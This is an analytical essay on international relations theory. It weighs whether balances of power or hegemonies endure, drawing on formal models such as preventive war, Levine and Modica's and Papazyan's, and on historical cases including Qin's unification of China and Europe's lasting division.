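The American states may be a case of convergence without conquest, since they accepted a common constitution after 1787, mostly by consent. Song could reply that humans all have similar minds, so the states did not differ in the way the theory requires, but that reply would also rule out the earlier orders of many sovereigns that Song cites as precedents. The American case also partly supports Song, because it took a war to settle whether a state could leave.

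None of Song's tests varies how hard it is to subdue or rule a rival, although this "cost of subordination" is one of the two conditions in the original claim. A direct test would compare groups whose members agree about who should have authority with groups whose members disagree, and make subduing and ruling rivals easy in some groups of each kind and hard in others. If rivals stayed independent whenever subordination was hard, whether or not they disagreed about authority, Song's account of disagreement would explain little of the result.

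## Whether a balance or a hegemony lasts

A rival that is too hard to subdue today may be easy to subdue in thirty years, because agents grow at different rates and some decline. An agent that expects to fall behind may therefore start a preventive war, attacking while it still has a good chance of winning.

### Fighting before it is too late

Suppose A and B share an income of 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. A would win a war now with probability 0.7. Once B has built up its industry and army, A's chance will be only 0.3. If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 a year. After the shift, B could expect 56 a year from fighting, so it will leave A no more than 44. A promise by B to keep paying A 56 has the same commitment problem as a promise to a disarmed rival, but here B's growth is enough to create the problem without anyone disarming.

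B can try to compensate A in advance for the shift in power. If the shift takes one year and A gets all the income that year, A will still be worse off in total within five years. If the shift takes ten years and A gets all the income for all ten, it will take about 47 years for A to be worse off in total, and a government that cares little about the distant future might accept that. A fast shift in power is therefore more dangerous than a slow shift of the same size.

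In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) object that this explanation of war leaves out how fighting solves the commitment problem. If both sides survive a battle and B is still going to grow, A has as much to fear as before. They model war as a series of battles, with opportunities to settle throughout. In their model, fighting can eventually bring peace because it destroys what the two sides could still win from each other. Conquest would also remove A's fear, but A would then have the burden of ruling B.

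With three or more rivals, one may outgrow all the others combined. In Niou and Ordeshook's coalition model, a state becomes unstoppable once it holds more than half of all resources. If three states hold 120, 100 and 80, and the leader grows by 5 percent a year while the others grow by 1 percent, the leader passes half in the eleventh year, so the other two have about ten years to act together. If they attack now and take 30 units from the leader, they delay this by only about eleven years, unless they also slow its growth. A balance of power among states that grow at different rates may therefore require repeated preventive wars.

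### When a challenger catches up

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). He described the international system as a pyramid, with a dominant power at the top, other great powers below it and weaker states at the bottom. He thought peace was most secure when the dominant power was far ahead, and that war became likely when a strong challenger that disliked the existing order caught up. A challenger satisfied with the order has little reason to fight, so the danger depends on a difference in aims as well as relative strength.

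Organski also expected the challenger to attack while it was still weaker. This is hard to reconcile with the logic of preventive war, in which a challenger that expects to keep growing should wait for better odds, while the dominant power has a reason to strike early. One answer is Michael Beckley's (2023) argument that rising powers have lashed out when they realized they would not catch up without drastic action, so a challenger may be most dangerous when it stops rising.

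Kim and Morrow raise a more basic objection. If everyone can see power shifting, the challenger should ask for more as it grows stronger and the leader should give way, so grievances never build up enough to cause a major war. Suppose the benefits at stake are worth 100, a war costs each side 10, and the challenger's chance of winning rises slowly from 0.3 to 0.5. If the challenger's share stays at 30, it gains from war once its chance passes 0.4. But the leader can avoid the war by gradually raising that share to 40. The leader then keeps 60, while a war at even odds would be worth 40 to it.

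Power transition theorists therefore have to explain why the leader does not make these concessions in time. It may fear that concessions would speed up the challenger's rise, or the two may be competing for a position that only one can hold. The theory's historical basis is also narrow. Xinru Ma and David Kang point out in *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024) that nearly all the cases in this literature are European and date from after 1820.

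### The rising cost of dominance

Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), explains why a leader's advantage shrinks. A state expands as long as each step brings it more than it costs. When expansion no longer brings a net gain, Gilpin argues, the cost of keeping what the state has tends to grow faster than its ability to pay. Allies leave more of the burden to the leader. Rivals copy its technology and become more expensive to hold off. The leader's own citizens consume more, which leaves less for investment and defense.

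Staying dominant can take up a growing share of a leader's income even if its cost grows only slightly faster than that income. If a leader spends 10 percent of its income on staying dominant, and this cost grows by 3 percent a year while income grows by 2 percent, the share reaches 20 percent after about 71 years and 40 percent after about 142. Kant thought a ruler's laws lose vigor as its territory grows, but in Gilpin's account, dominance can become unaffordable even if the territory stays the same.

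A leader in this position can raise taxes, give up some commitments or attack the challenger. If its costs still exceed its means, Gilpin expects a hegemonic war, which decides who will lead the system. The winner sets new terms, and the process starts again. *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin, 1988) traces the idea to Thucydides, who thought the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta made the Peloponnesian War inevitable.

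But the cost of dominance does not always grow faster than the leader's income. American military spending fell from about a tenth of national output in the 1950s to less than 4 percent in the early 2020s, and the United States kept most of its alliances. Gilpin identifies reasons why a hegemony may end, but we cannot predict from them how long it will last.

### What chance does over centuries

*War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) extends the bargaining model of war to any number of countries. Each country's military strength varies randomly over time. All the countries have complete information, so they cannot go to war merely because they disagree about who would win.

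Random shifts in power threaten a balance because a conqueror may need only one good opportunity to end it. Suppose a country would normally lose more than it gained by conquest, but each year there is a 1 percent chance that one country becomes strong enough to gain from conquering all the others. The balance then has a 37 percent chance of surviving a century and less than a 2 percent chance of surviving four. If conquered countries never recover their independence, hegemony will eventually replace the balance. A balance can last indefinitely only if power never shifts that far, if the threatened countries can always buy off or deter the attacker, or if conquered countries can free themselves again.

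The economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica allow for that last possibility in *Intervention and Peace* (2016), which models two societies fighting over a region divided into units of land. At most one unit changes hands at a time. A society's strength depends on how much land it holds and how well its institutions turn land into fighting power. Each gain strengthens the winner and weakens the loser, so a lead tends to grow until one society holds everything. Even then, rebels have a small chance of taking a province.

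Levine and Modica write the chance of an unlikely loss as roughly εʳ. Here ε is a small number that represents the importance of luck, and r is the ruler's resistance to the loss. To find out how long a hegemony lasts, one adds up the resistances along the easiest path to its overthrow. If the total is R, the expected time until the fall is of the order of

1/εᴿ.

Let ε be 0.1, and suppose a hegemon has a resistance of 2 to losing its first province, 1 to losing a second and none after that. Rebels then have a 1 percent chance of taking a province in any year. If they take one, they have about a 10 percent chance of taking another before the hegemon recovers the first. Rebels therefore take a first province about once a century, and one in ten of these rebellions succeeds, so the hegemony lasts around 1,000 years. If ε is 0.2, rebels take a first province every 25 years, one in five of these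 rebellions succeeds, and the hegemony lasts around 125 years.

The same calculation shows which of two societies will rule longer. If overthrowing A's hegemony takes a total resistance of 3 and overthrowing B's takes 2, A rules about ten times as long as B when ε is 0.1. B still rules some of the time, because a run of luck can bring the weaker society to power.

### Which rulers last

Levine and Modica extend this to many societies in a chapter of *The Handbook of Historical Economics*, edited by Bisin and Federico (2021). When luck matters little and no strong outsider interferes, the region spends nearly all its time under the hegemony of one society, the most powerful of those whose institutions can last. Fanatical movements may be stronger for a while, and in the model they are the most likely to bring down a hegemon, but they soon lose the land they take.

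How long a ruler keeps power depends more on its strength at its weakest moment than on its average strength. A society with a strength of 60 at all times will keep power longer than one with a strength of 100 in good times but 40 in a depression, because rebels can win during a single depression. A society that only defends its territory also does badly in the long run, because it occasionally loses a province to a neighbor and never takes one back. If Levine and Modica are right, a balance among rivals who want only to be left alone will not last once an expansionist society appears among them.

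A lasting ruler is not necessarily good for its subjects either. In the model, a society's strength depends on the output left over for fighting after its people have met their basic needs. A population of 100 that produces 150 units and needs 100 to survive has 50 left. A population of 60 that produces 130 and needs 60 has 70 left and is stronger, but only if it spends this surplus on swords. If it buys jewelry instead, its people may be happier, but it is less likely to survive as an independent society.

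Levine and Modica checked the model's account of how a hegemony falls against the history of the Qing dynasty, which ruled China until the revolution of 1911. The Qing survived many revolts in the nineteenth century, including one that lasted fifteen years, but the successful revolution took less than a year. Rival forces then fought over the country for 35 years before the Communists won control of the mainland in about three years. The model predicts this pattern of many failed revolts, a sudden collapse, a long period of disorder and a quick reunification. But they chose this case because its history is well documented, and a single case cannot show that hegemonies usually fall this way.

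In these models, as in the coalition models, the winner bears no cost for fighting or ruling. The cost of subordination is therefore low, and hegemony might no longer prevail if that cost were high.

### Outsiders who keep a balance going

According to Levine and Modica, hegemonies prevailed about 37 percent of the time in China, India and Europe over roughly the two thousand years before the Industrial Revolution, with Europe given half the weight of each other region. Hegemonies were common in China, rare in Europe and absent in India. Levine and Modica attribute the difference to outsiders, who could intervene in a region while desert, mountains or sea protected them from a counterattack. England, for example, repeatedly joined the weaker side in continental wars.

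Outside help can produce a quiet standoff or a long war, depending on when it arrives. Suppose two equally capable societies fight over 11 provinces, and each society's strength equals the number of provinces it holds. A side is safe from further losses only if it is stronger than its enemy by at least 4. Outsiders add 11 to a side's strength when it falls to a certain number of provinces, and withdraw when it recovers. The table shows where the fighting settles down.

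| Outsiders help a side that holds | Provinces held by the first side | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They never help | 0 or 11 | One side conquers the other |
| 2 or fewer | 2 to 3, or 8 to 9 | Cold peace |
| 3 or fewer | Anywhere from 3 to 8 | Prolonged war |
| 5 or fewer | 5 to 6 | Cold peace |

In a cold peace, a single border province changes hands from time to time. If outsiders wait to help a side until it has only two provinces, that side can win back a third, but its enemy is then strong enough to retake it. If they step in at three, that side can win back a fourth and reach a point where neither side is safe. The war then ranges over five provinces until the other side is down to three and gets help. Helping even earlier leaves the two sides less to fight over.

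These results complicate the idea that a balance of power is better than hegemony. Levine and Modica estimate that the Sri Lankan civil war, which they classify as a cold peace, killed about 20 people per 100,000 each year for 26 years. The war between India and Pakistan after the British left in 1947 killed about 250 per 100,000 but lasted only about a year. The cold peace therefore killed about twice as many people per 100,000 overall. However, outside intervention of this kind can save the weaker side from conquest.

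It is less clear that the strength of outsiders explains the differences between China, India and Europe. Levine and Modica measure that strength partly by population. Mongolia had less than half a percent of China's population, while England had about 8 percent of continental Europe's and Central Asia about 5 percent of India's. But the Mongols conquered all of China in the thirteenth century, so population is a poor guide to outsiders' strength. There are also only three regions to compare, so many other explanations would fit equally well.

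The theory also depends on what counts as the region. England was outside continental Europe but part of the world system. If all the rivals can reach one another, no one can intervene from a safe distance, and a balance has to survive some other way.

### Why large groups may concentrate power

In Papazyan's model, power can become concentrated without anyone conquering anyone else. Several family lines compete, generation after generation, for a prize worth 1. Each generation inherits its parents' power, some of which wears away, and decides how much new power to build. Building it quickly costs disproportionately more than building it slowly. The winner takes the whole prize, and the chance of winning follows Hirshleifer's difference formula, extended to any number of contestants. With λ as the counterpart of k in that formula, a contestant whose chance is p gains

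λp(1 − p)

in its chance of winning for each small unit of extra power. If λ is 4, this gain is 1 when p is one half, 0.36 when p is 0.1 and only 0.08 when p is 0.02. Contestants who are far behind therefore have little reason to invest. Catching up would also require them to build faster than the leader, at a higher cost per unit. They stop investing, their power wears away, and the leader's advantage grows.

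Papazyan proves that the distribution of power can settle in only three ways. Everyone may hold the same amount, either the maximum possible or none. A few may hold the maximum while the rest have none, which is an oligarchy. Or one contestant may hold all the power, which Papazyan calls a dictatorship. The outcome depends on where the group starts. Contestants who begin nearly equal spur one another on until all reach the maximum, while a contestant who begins well ahead discourages the others.

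Equality at the maximum becomes harder to maintain as the group grows. Among N equals, each has a 1/N chance of winning, so the gain from another unit of power is λ(N − 1)/N². Equality lasts only if this gain exceeds the cost of replacing a unit of power as it wears away. If that cost is 0.5 and λ is 4, each member of a group of six gains 0.56 and keeps investing, but each member of a group of seven gains only 0.49 and lets its power decline. Raising λ to 8 increases the largest group of equals from 6 to 14.

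A dictatorship can survive in a much larger group. With λ again at 4, the dictator keeps enough power to win about 85 percent of the time. In a group of seven, each of the others wins about 2.4 percent of the time and would gain 0.1 from a unit of power. If the first unit costs more than this, none of them invests. The dictator also holds more power in a larger group, because the others have more chances between them to win the prize by luck.

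Papazyan attributes the concentration of power mainly to the difference formula and the rising cost of building power quickly. The contestants' short lives also matter, because equality at the maximum would be the only stable outcome if they cared enough about the distant future. In the model, the weak also cannot pool their power against a leader, as members of a coalition can. Papazyan's conclusion that power in large societies must fall into the hands of a few is therefore less general than it sounds.

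Papazyan's conditions also allow a large group to have no leader. Suppose the first unit of power costs 0.2. In a group of 19 powerless contestants, that unit would bring its holder slightly less than 0.2, so nobody begins to arm. Papazyan treats this case as more or less trivial, but a dictatorship also requires the first unit to cost something, since otherwise those who hold nothing would enter the contest. Any such cost makes universal disarmament stable too if the group is large enough. Whether the group ends up with a dictator or with nobody armed depends on how it starts.

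Even Papazyan's dictator just wins the prize most of the time and gives the others no orders. It discourages them from competing by being far ahead, and governing them might take far more resources than that.

### Wendt's argument for a world state

Levine and Modica's hegemon is always open to rebellion. The political scientist Alexander Wendt argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that the struggle against domination will end in an order without this weakness. He builds on the philosopher Hegel's idea that people struggle for recognition, meaning acceptance by others as free agents with rights. A master may get labor from people he treats as slaves, but denying them recognition gives them a lasting reason to resist.

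Groups struggle for recognition as well, and without a common authority, states can do so by fighting. Wendt adds that rivalry between states makes military technology increasingly destructive, so even strong states cannot protect their people alone. He expects states to respond in stages. They first recognize one another's sovereignty, then also settle disputes without war, then defend one another against aggressors, and finally accept a common authority over the use of force.

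This world state would have a monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. It would not need a single army or a central government like that of a modern nation, and existing states could keep much of their autonomy. Anarchy among the states would end without any of them ruling the others. Wendt's argument is therefore compatible with the claim that no rival can permanently subordinate the rest. He thinks a world empire that denied its subjects recognition would be unstable for the same reason anarchy is.

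Whether unrecognized subjects can force a change depends on how much a ruler loses by repressing them. Suppose a ruler loses 20 a year to their resistance and would lose 5 in privileges by recognizing them. The ruler then does better to recognize them. If surveillance and cheap weapons reduced the losses from repression to 3, the ruler would do better to continue it, however much the subjects resented their position. Wendt's conclusion requires that no ruler can keep these losses so low indefinitely. Groups that want recognition may also demand their own state, as many did during decolonization, which increases the number of sovereign states instead of uniting them.

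In 2005, Vaughn Shannon criticized Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable for leaving too little room for human choice. Wendt was known for arguing that states make anarchy what it is through their own ideas and practices. Shannon objected that, if so, states can also choose to stop short of a world state. Wendt replied that the outcome can be inevitable even if people make free choices along the way. They can delay it or reach it by a different route, but he thinks any order that denies some people recognition will keep producing pressure for change.

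This reply answers the charge that Wendt treats people as puppets, but it makes his prediction harder to test. A common authority set up by states would confirm the prediction, but Wendt could call another two centuries of refusal a delay. Continuing pressure for change also need not lead to a world state. Resentful subjects might repeatedly replace one ruler with another, as in Levine and Modica's model.

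### What "stable" means

The disagreement about whether balances or hegemonies last is partly a disagreement about the word "stable".

| Account | An order is stable if |
|---|---|
| Power transition theory | No major war over leadership breaks out |
| Gilpin | No state expects to gain by trying to change the system |
| Levine and Modica | The system spends nearly all its time there when luck matters little |
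| Papazyan | Power returns to the same distribution after any small disturbance |
| Wendt | Nobody is left with an unmet demand for recognition |

Levine and Modica can count a war as stable if two sides keep trading the same five provinces, because neither side ever wins. A power transition theorist would not call that war stable if the sides were fighting over who leads the system. Gilpin may consider an empire that crushes every revolt stable even if Wendt does not.

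Several outcomes can meet Papazyan's definition at once. With λ at 4 and the same costs as before, a group of five can stay equal or stay under a dictator, depending on how it began. If large shocks occasionally moved the group from one outcome to the other, only the one that was harder to leave would normally meet Levine and Modica's definition. The group's starting point would then matter for a while but not in the very long run.

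Song does not specify how long a hierarchy has to last to count as stable. If hegemonies last 300 years on average and the periods of division between them last 100, every hegemony eventually falls, but there is a hegemon three quarters of the time.

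## What the history of state systems shows

Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1993 that hegemony leads to balance and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Most of the evidence for this came from Europe since about 1500, the same history that had suggested the theory. Researchers have since looked at other parts of the world, where one state quite often conquered its rivals.

### Eight systems outside modern Europe

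*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines eight cases: Assyria's wars in the Middle East between 900 and 600 BCE, the Greek cities' struggle with Persia, the rise of Rome (two cases), ancient India, China before its unification in 221 BCE, East Asian diplomacy between 1300 and 1900, and the Americas from 1400 to 1800. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents them at greater length.

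The researchers call a system balanced if it has two or more leading powers, and hierarchic if a single state dominates most of it politically and militarily. A hierarchic system can therefore include members that the dominant state does not control. Rome's system counts as hierarchic, although the Parthian Empire and the larger German tribes remained independent. A stricter definition would leave hardly any hierarchic systems to study.

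In case after case, one state came to dominate. A wider survey in the book classifies systems by decade over a combined total of about 7,500 years and finds balanced and unbalanced distributions of power about equally common. That is more hegemony than Levine and Modica counted, but they used different regions and definitions. Both counts rest on fewer independent observations than they appear to, because an empire that lasts 400 years contributes 40 decades.

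The cases also differ in how much the dominant state controlled. Korean kings acknowledged the Ming emperor of China as their superior but governed their own kingdom. Assyria repeatedly changed how it controlled Babylonia. Subjects lose less by submitting to a ruler who demands little, so the East Asian order's long survival is weak evidence that a more intrusive ruler could also have lasted.

### Why the resistance failed

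States might try to stop a hegemon and fail, so Kaufman and colleagues also look at what the threatened states did. They count an alliance as balancing only if it targets the state that might come to dominate the whole system. A small kingdom that joins the strongest power against a neighbor counts as bandwagoning, even if the neighbor is the more immediate danger.

Free riding accounts for some of the failures, but states were also often unsure which rival was most dangerous. Several great powers might want to dominate at once, and an alliance that weakened one could help another do so. Distance added to the uncertainty, since a state might reasonably side with a strong but remote power against a weaker one next door.

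Divisions inside the threatened states could help the attacker too. Thucydides describes many cities that fell because a faction inside opened the gates. When rulers wanted to strengthen their states by copying a successful rival's army or tax system, nobles and officials who stood to lose often opposed them.

Wohlforth and colleagues conclude that hegemony is likely when the rising state can govern its conquests well enough to draw strength from them, and when no new powers enter the system from outside. Suppose a conquered province yields 10 units of revenue a year. If governing it costs 12, the conquest leaves the conqueror weaker and less able to keep expanding. If better administration reduces the cost to 6, the remaining 4 can pay for the next war.

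New powers can enter when a system expands. Russia and later the United States joined European politics from its edges and helped stop states at its center from dominating it. An empire can even create such opponents, because tribes under pressure on its borders have a reason to organize into states.

Heterogeneity appears mainly in the hypothesis that people attached to a local identity resist imperial rule more fiercely, which makes revolts more frequent and empires less stable. Differences could plausibly make an empire harder to govern in this way. However, the case studies measure neither identity nor how hard the empires were to govern, and historians who know that an empire lasted may be inclined to judge its administration effective.

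### How much the theory promises

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni objected in a 2009 comment that these cases do not refute balance-of-power theory. The disagreement depends largely on how strong the theory's claim is. One lasting hegemony is enough to refute the claim that hegemony never lasts in a system of independent states. The weaker claim that threatened states tend to resist can still be true if a hegemon wins because its rivals resisted too late or too weakly.

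Wohlforth and colleagues argue that their choice of cases does not matter because they tested the universal claim that balancing always succeeds. This is a good answer to the charge that they picked convenient examples, but only for that claim. Estimating how often balancing succeeds requires a representative sample, and their eight well-documented cases may not be one.

Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory in 2009 and summarized the results in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* on the blog Duck of Minerva. He concluded that the evidence ruled out the stronger versions of the theory. A weak version was still defensible, but only if it separated the pressures Waltz described from his predictions about outcomes. In that version, relative power still influences what states do, but this does not imply that a balance will result.

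Song's claim is harder to refute in this way. If a conqueror succeeded, Song could say the rivals were too similar or the cost of subordination too low. Unless someone measures both conditions without looking at who won, the claim fits every case.

### Leading armies and leading navies

Jack Levy and William Thompson compared alliances over about five centuries of European history. They found that the great powers had no general habit of combining against the strongest state on the continent, but tended to do so when that state held a third or more of the great powers' total military capability. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, a leader becomes unstoppable at half of the total, so the European powers usually combined before a leader reached that point.

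*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), by the same two scholars, examines alliances for and against the leading naval power. Balancing was much rarer here. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and opposing alliances were fewer and smaller when naval power was more concentrated in one state.

Levy and Thompson's explanation is that a sea power usually has a small army and wants access to markets more than it wants its neighbors' land. This fits the idea that states resist less when they expect to lose less by submitting, but they measured ships, armies and alliances, not what any state expected to lose or how much the states differed in aims or judgment.

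Geography may also explain part of the contrast. When Austria or Prussia allied with Britain against Napoleon, it sided with the leading sea power against the leading land power. Britain attracted allies partly because France was so much closer to them.

### How Qin overcame its rivals

Like modern Europe, China between 656 and 221 BCE had sovereign states, permanent rivalry and shifting alliances. For about three centuries, every state that tried to dominate the others failed. Then Qin, a kingdom on the western edge that had long been weaker than its main rivals, conquered them all. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui (2004) compares this system with Europe between 1495 and 1815 and asks why the two ended so differently.

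Qin began a thorough reform of its government in 356 BCE. It gave land to all registered men and taxed nearly everything they produced above subsistence. It conscripted the male population, rewarded soldiers with land and honors for victories, and punished desertion with torture or death. Appointed officials replaced the nobility, and their authority reached individual households.

Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BCE, but 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221 BCE, and it won 47 of those 51. It expanded in small steps, taking nearby land first and using it as a base for the next campaign, which made it easier to fight far from home.

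Qin's rivals knew about balancing, and diplomats urged them to unite. The Qin strategist Zhang Yi thought this hopeless, since "even blood brothers fight over money". Other states formed alliances in response to only eight of Qin's 51 wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat Qin without stopping its rise. Meanwhile, the six other leading states fought 27 wars among themselves. Until the 280s, another state, Qi, looked at least as dangerous as Qin, and the only alliance that crushed a great power in those years was the one against Qi.

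Qin made cooperation even harder by deceiving and bribing its opponents. In 312 BCE, it promised the king of Chu 600 li of land (a li is about half a kilometer) if he abandoned his alliance with Qi. He did, but Qin gave him only 6 li. After winning battles, Qin killed many enemy soldiers so that the defeated state could not recover quickly.

By 257 BCE, Qin held about half the territory, and Hui judges that the other six states together could no longer match it. Yet ten years later, an alliance under a single commander drove Qin's armies back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials in the commander's home state to spread a rumor that he wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and the alliance fell apart. Qin's rivals could still win if they fought together, even against a lead that would be decisive in Niou and Ordeshook's model.

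Qin's last six conquests took only nine years, from 230 to 221 BCE. Hui explains the speed partly by how the defeated states governed themselves. Like Qin, they had appointed officials and organized administrations, so Qin could turn them into new prefectures and counties. A land ruled by many local lords with personal followings would have been harder to take over whole. The rivals' similarity to their conqueror made them easier to rule here, which somewhat supports the idea that heterogeneity protects independence.

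Qin's heavy taxes, military service and forced labor left many subjects with little to lose by rebelling, and the dynasty collapsed in 206 BCE, fifteen years after unification. But the Han dynasty rebuilt the empire using the administration that Qin had created, so the hierarchy returned under new rulers. Measuring stability only by how long one dynasty lasted would miss this continuity.

### Why Europe did not follow

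In Hui's account, the rulers who tried to dominate Europe had weak states. Around 1500, the French kings and the Habsburgs wanted larger armies but did not build the administration needed to raise them from their own populations. Instead, they hired mercenaries, borrowed at high cost and sold public offices. Mercenaries mutinied when their pay was late, lenders took over future taxes, and officials who had bought their posts kept part of the revenue. France and the Habsburgs checked each other largely because neither could fight a war through to victory.

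These states could win battles but could rarely hold or profit from what they had won. The cost of subordination was therefore high, but much of it came from the attackers' own inefficiency rather than from any unusual strength or difference in their intended victims. Reform could reduce that inefficiency. Prussia, Russia and Austria reformed in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and afterwards divided Poland among themselves.

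Revolutionary France introduced conscription, national taxation and promotion by merit, and under Napoleon it came close to dominating the continent. But it depended on others far more than Qin had. Napoleon took about 600,000 troops to Russia in 1812, and allies supplied half of them, along with other resources. Qin had sent an army of the same reported size against Chu using only its own people, although France may have had a larger population than all the warring states combined. When Napoleon's fortunes turned, his allies deserted him, and Britain used money to encourage them. He could not kill off defeated armies as Qin had, because he needed them for the next campaign.

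Hui rejects several other explanations for the contrast. Geography does not explain it, because mountains and rivers also divided China. Military technology does not explain it either, because artillery should have made conquest easier in Europe than swords and crossbows did in China. Hui also rejects the idea that the Chinese states were too alike to remain separate, because England and France belonged to a common civilization too.

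The counts of wars and alliances are useful, but they don't measure cost. Hui infers that Qin's reforms were more effective partly from the victories that followed, but good generals, luck or better land could also explain some of those victories. The comparison also has only one system on each side, so we cannot tell how much each difference between them contributed.

### Europe after Rome

At its height, Rome ruled about four out of five Europeans, and no later state came near that share. Walter Scheidel asks why in *Escape from Rome* (2019). Rome's fall needs little explanation, since empires fell in China as well. The puzzle is why nobody in Europe rebuilt the empire.

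Scheidel's answer is partly that large territories were hard to rule. The Germanic kings who took over Rome's western provinces gradually lost the ability to collect regular taxes. They paid their followers in land instead, which gave those followers their own incomes and soldiers. Bishops, nobles and later self-governing towns limited what a king could demand. Even a successful conqueror such as Charlemagne lacked the officials and revenue to hold an empire together for long.

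He also points to geography and to the steppe, the grassland that stretches from Hungary to Manchuria. Northern China faced powerful nomads across an open frontier, which gave people there a reason to support a large state and repeatedly brought in conquerors able to found one. Western Europe was farther from this pressure.

To judge whether an empire could have returned, Scheidel considers later candidates, including the Byzantine emperors, the Arabs, the Mongols, the Habsburgs and Napoleon, and asks how much history would have to change for each to succeed. He thinks the changes would have to be large in every case. This method is careful, but it depends on judgments about wars that never took place. Weak taxation, independent towns, mountains and distance from the steppe occurred together in Western Europe, so researchers cannot separate their effects by studying that region alone.

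China's record is also less uniform than the contrast suggests. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) cites a count by which China was unified for 1,142 of the 2,132 years between 221 BCE and 1911, about 54 percent. For most of the rest, several Chinese states existed side by side.

### Simulated state systems

Because there are so few real cases, some researchers have built simulated state systems that they can run many times. In the 1970s, Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka simulated a map of hexagonal states that attacked when they believed they were strong enough. One state often conquered all the others, because each victory gave the winner more resources for the next war. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll developed the design in *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990), varying the rules states used to choose their wars and allies.

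Lars-Erik Cederman, in *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997), found that making defense easier does not reliably prevent a hegemon and can sometimes help produce one. If states need a large advantage before attacking, most neighbors remain deadlocked. A state that breaks out of its local deadlock then meets only small opponents, because other states have been unable to grow.

The states in these simulations differ in size and in their rules for going to war. They have no languages, religions or views about who should rule, so we can learn from the results about strength and what it takes to subdue a rival, but very little about differences in aims or judgment.

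### The fractured-land model

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues use a simulation to test an old explanation for why Europe stayed divided and China did not. According to the writer Jared Diamond, mountains, forests and an irregular coastline kept Europe divided. Critics reply that China is more mountainous than Europe. More than a third of China's traditional farming regions lies above 1,000 meters, compared with about 6 percent of Europe.

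The model divides the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into 65,641 hexagons. Each has a radius of 28 kilometers, about a day's walk, and starts as an independent state in 1000 BCE. The simulation runs in five-year steps until 1500 CE. Each hexagon has a farm productivity, based on the best grain people could have grown there, and obstacles based on rough terrain, heat and cold.

Productive land attracts more border conflicts. When states i and j fight over a border, the chance that i wins depends on the total productivity of each state, written Yᵢ and Yⱼ, and on the obstacles in the two hexagons where they meet:

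πᵢ = Yᵢ / ((Yᵢ + Yⱼ)(1 + D)).

Here D is the larger of the two obstacle values. On easy land, D is 0 and the formula reduces to the ratio form with m = 1. In very rough terrain, D is about 2. If a state with 60 units of resources fights one with 40 in such terrain, the stronger wins 20 percent of the time, the weaker wins 13 percent, and the other two thirds of wars change nothing. The winner takes a single hexagon, not the whole enemy state. Wars across water are rarer, and a state can use only a third of its overseas resources in them.

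States can also lose land through secession. In each period, the chance that a border hexagon breaks away is

0.00001 × (its obstacle value) × (the state's number of border hexagons).

If the obstacle value is 2 everywhere along the border, a state with 100 border hexagons loses one about every 25 years. With 200, each hexagon is twice as likely to secede and there are twice as many of them, so the state loses four in the same time. The researchers estimate that a state covering western Europe would have to conquer about 90 hexagons every 250 years to make up for secession, while one covering China would need only about 22.

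The researchers try to include the cost of rule in their model, but that cost depends little on heterogeneity. They assume that a larger state is more diverse and therefore more likely to lose territory. But they multiply its size by the share of its hexagons that lie on the border, so size cancels out and only the length of the border matters. In the model, two provinces with the same terrain are equally loyal even if their people speak different languages.

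### What divides Europe in the model

The researchers ran each version 30 times and measured unification by squaring each state's share of a region and adding the results. The measure is 1 when one state holds the whole region and 0.2 when five states hold equal shares. In the standard version, China passes 0.5 around 500 CE and approaches 1 by 1500, while western Europe is still at about 0.2. The researchers then removed parts of the geography to see which mattered.

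| Removed from the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Obstacles from heat and cold | China unifies first, but Europe is more unified by 1500 than in the standard version |
| All obstacles from terrain, climate and sea | China unifies first, and Europe catches up a few centuries later |
| Differences in farm productivity | Almost the same as the standard version |
| All obstacles and all differences in productivity | China and Europe unify at a similar pace |

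Either kind of geography is therefore enough to put China ahead. The effect of mountains depends on their location, not their number. The Alps and the Pyrenees separate regions that are each rich enough to support a strong state. China's roughest land lies mostly in the south and west, while the north has a large, flat and fertile plain. A state that unites this plain has more resources than any rival in the hills around it.

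The formula for secession includes the obstacle value, so setting all the obstacles to zero makes Europe easier to conquer and also stops every province from breaking away. The runs without obstacles therefore do not show whether Europe unites because it is easier to conquer or easier to hold. A run that removed the obstacles to conquest but kept secession would help to separate the two effects.

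The main result otherwise holds. China still unifies faster than Europe when the researchers use different data on soil and climate, choose opponents at random, or add rivers and the steppe. Another test starts from the map of 250 CE, when the Roman Empire still existed and China had split into three kingdoms. China still overtakes Europe in unification, and once the simulated Rome collapses, no state rebuilds it. The model produces large Mediterranean empires from scratch only when the sea is surrounded by richer farmland and Rome has a military advantage, and even these empires seldom extend beyond the Alps.

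### Geography or strategy?

The simulated states cannot form alliances, copy one another's reforms or plan a series of conquests. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues expect that adding these abilities would strengthen their result. Europe had several centers around which a coalition could form, whereas in China, they suggest, resisting the leading northern state was futile and the weaker states did better to join it.

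Hui's evidence makes that last suggestion doubtful for the period before 221 BCE. Qin's rivals were strong for most of that period, and an alliance could still defeat Qin as late as 247 BCE. They failed in large part because they fought each other and took bribes. But Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues point out that Qin's rivals also carried out reforms, which makes it harder to credit Qin's success to reform alone.

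Qin's location is also a problem for the simple version of the simulation. Qin was based on the Guanzhong Plain in the northwest, but in the standard runs, every unification of China starts on the northern plain or along the Yangtze. Guanzhong appears among the starting points only after the researchers add the influence of the steppe and of the region's easily worked soil. Geography may explain why someone was likely to unite China, but Hui's account of reform and diplomacy better explains why Qin did it and why it happened then.

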